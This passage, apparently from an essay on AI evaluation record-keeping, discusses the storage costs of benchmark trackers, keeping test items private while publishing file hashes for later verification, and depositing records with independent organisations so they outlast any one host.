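Storing old scores takes little space. A tracker with 500 models that saved every value daily would add about 180,000 rows a year, few enough for an ordinary spreadsheet. Storing every answer takes far more space. Many of the detailed files from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard have about 43,000 rows for one model, and its final table has about 4,580 models. If all the files were that size, the full record would have nearly 200 million rows.

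Staff time is probably the larger burden. METR already skips some models because its capacity is limited, and documenting old estimates would leave less time for new ones. A sensible compromise would be to save the whole output table automatically at every update and keep the more detailed records only for models near a threshold that people care about.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Outsiders can't fully check a correction without seeing the test items, but if a tracker publishes the items, companies may train on them and later scores will mean less. When METR tests an open model through an outside provider, it requires the provider to retain no data, to protect its private tasks.

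A tracker can keep its tasks private and publish the result for each one under a code number. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. When the tracker retires the test, it can release the file, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that the file existed when the tracker published the hash, but not that the answers in it were right. Until the release, outsiders have to trust the tracker or an auditor who has agreed to keep the tasks secret.

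The hash is also useless if the file disappears. Papers with Code closed even though it had the backing of a large company and a partnership with arXiv, the main archive for papers in the field. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that a corporate sponsor is not enough to make research infrastructure permanent. They propose that journals and conferences hold the records of independent checks. A simpler precaution for a tracker is to deposit each vintage with at least two organisations that don't depend on each other for money or servers.
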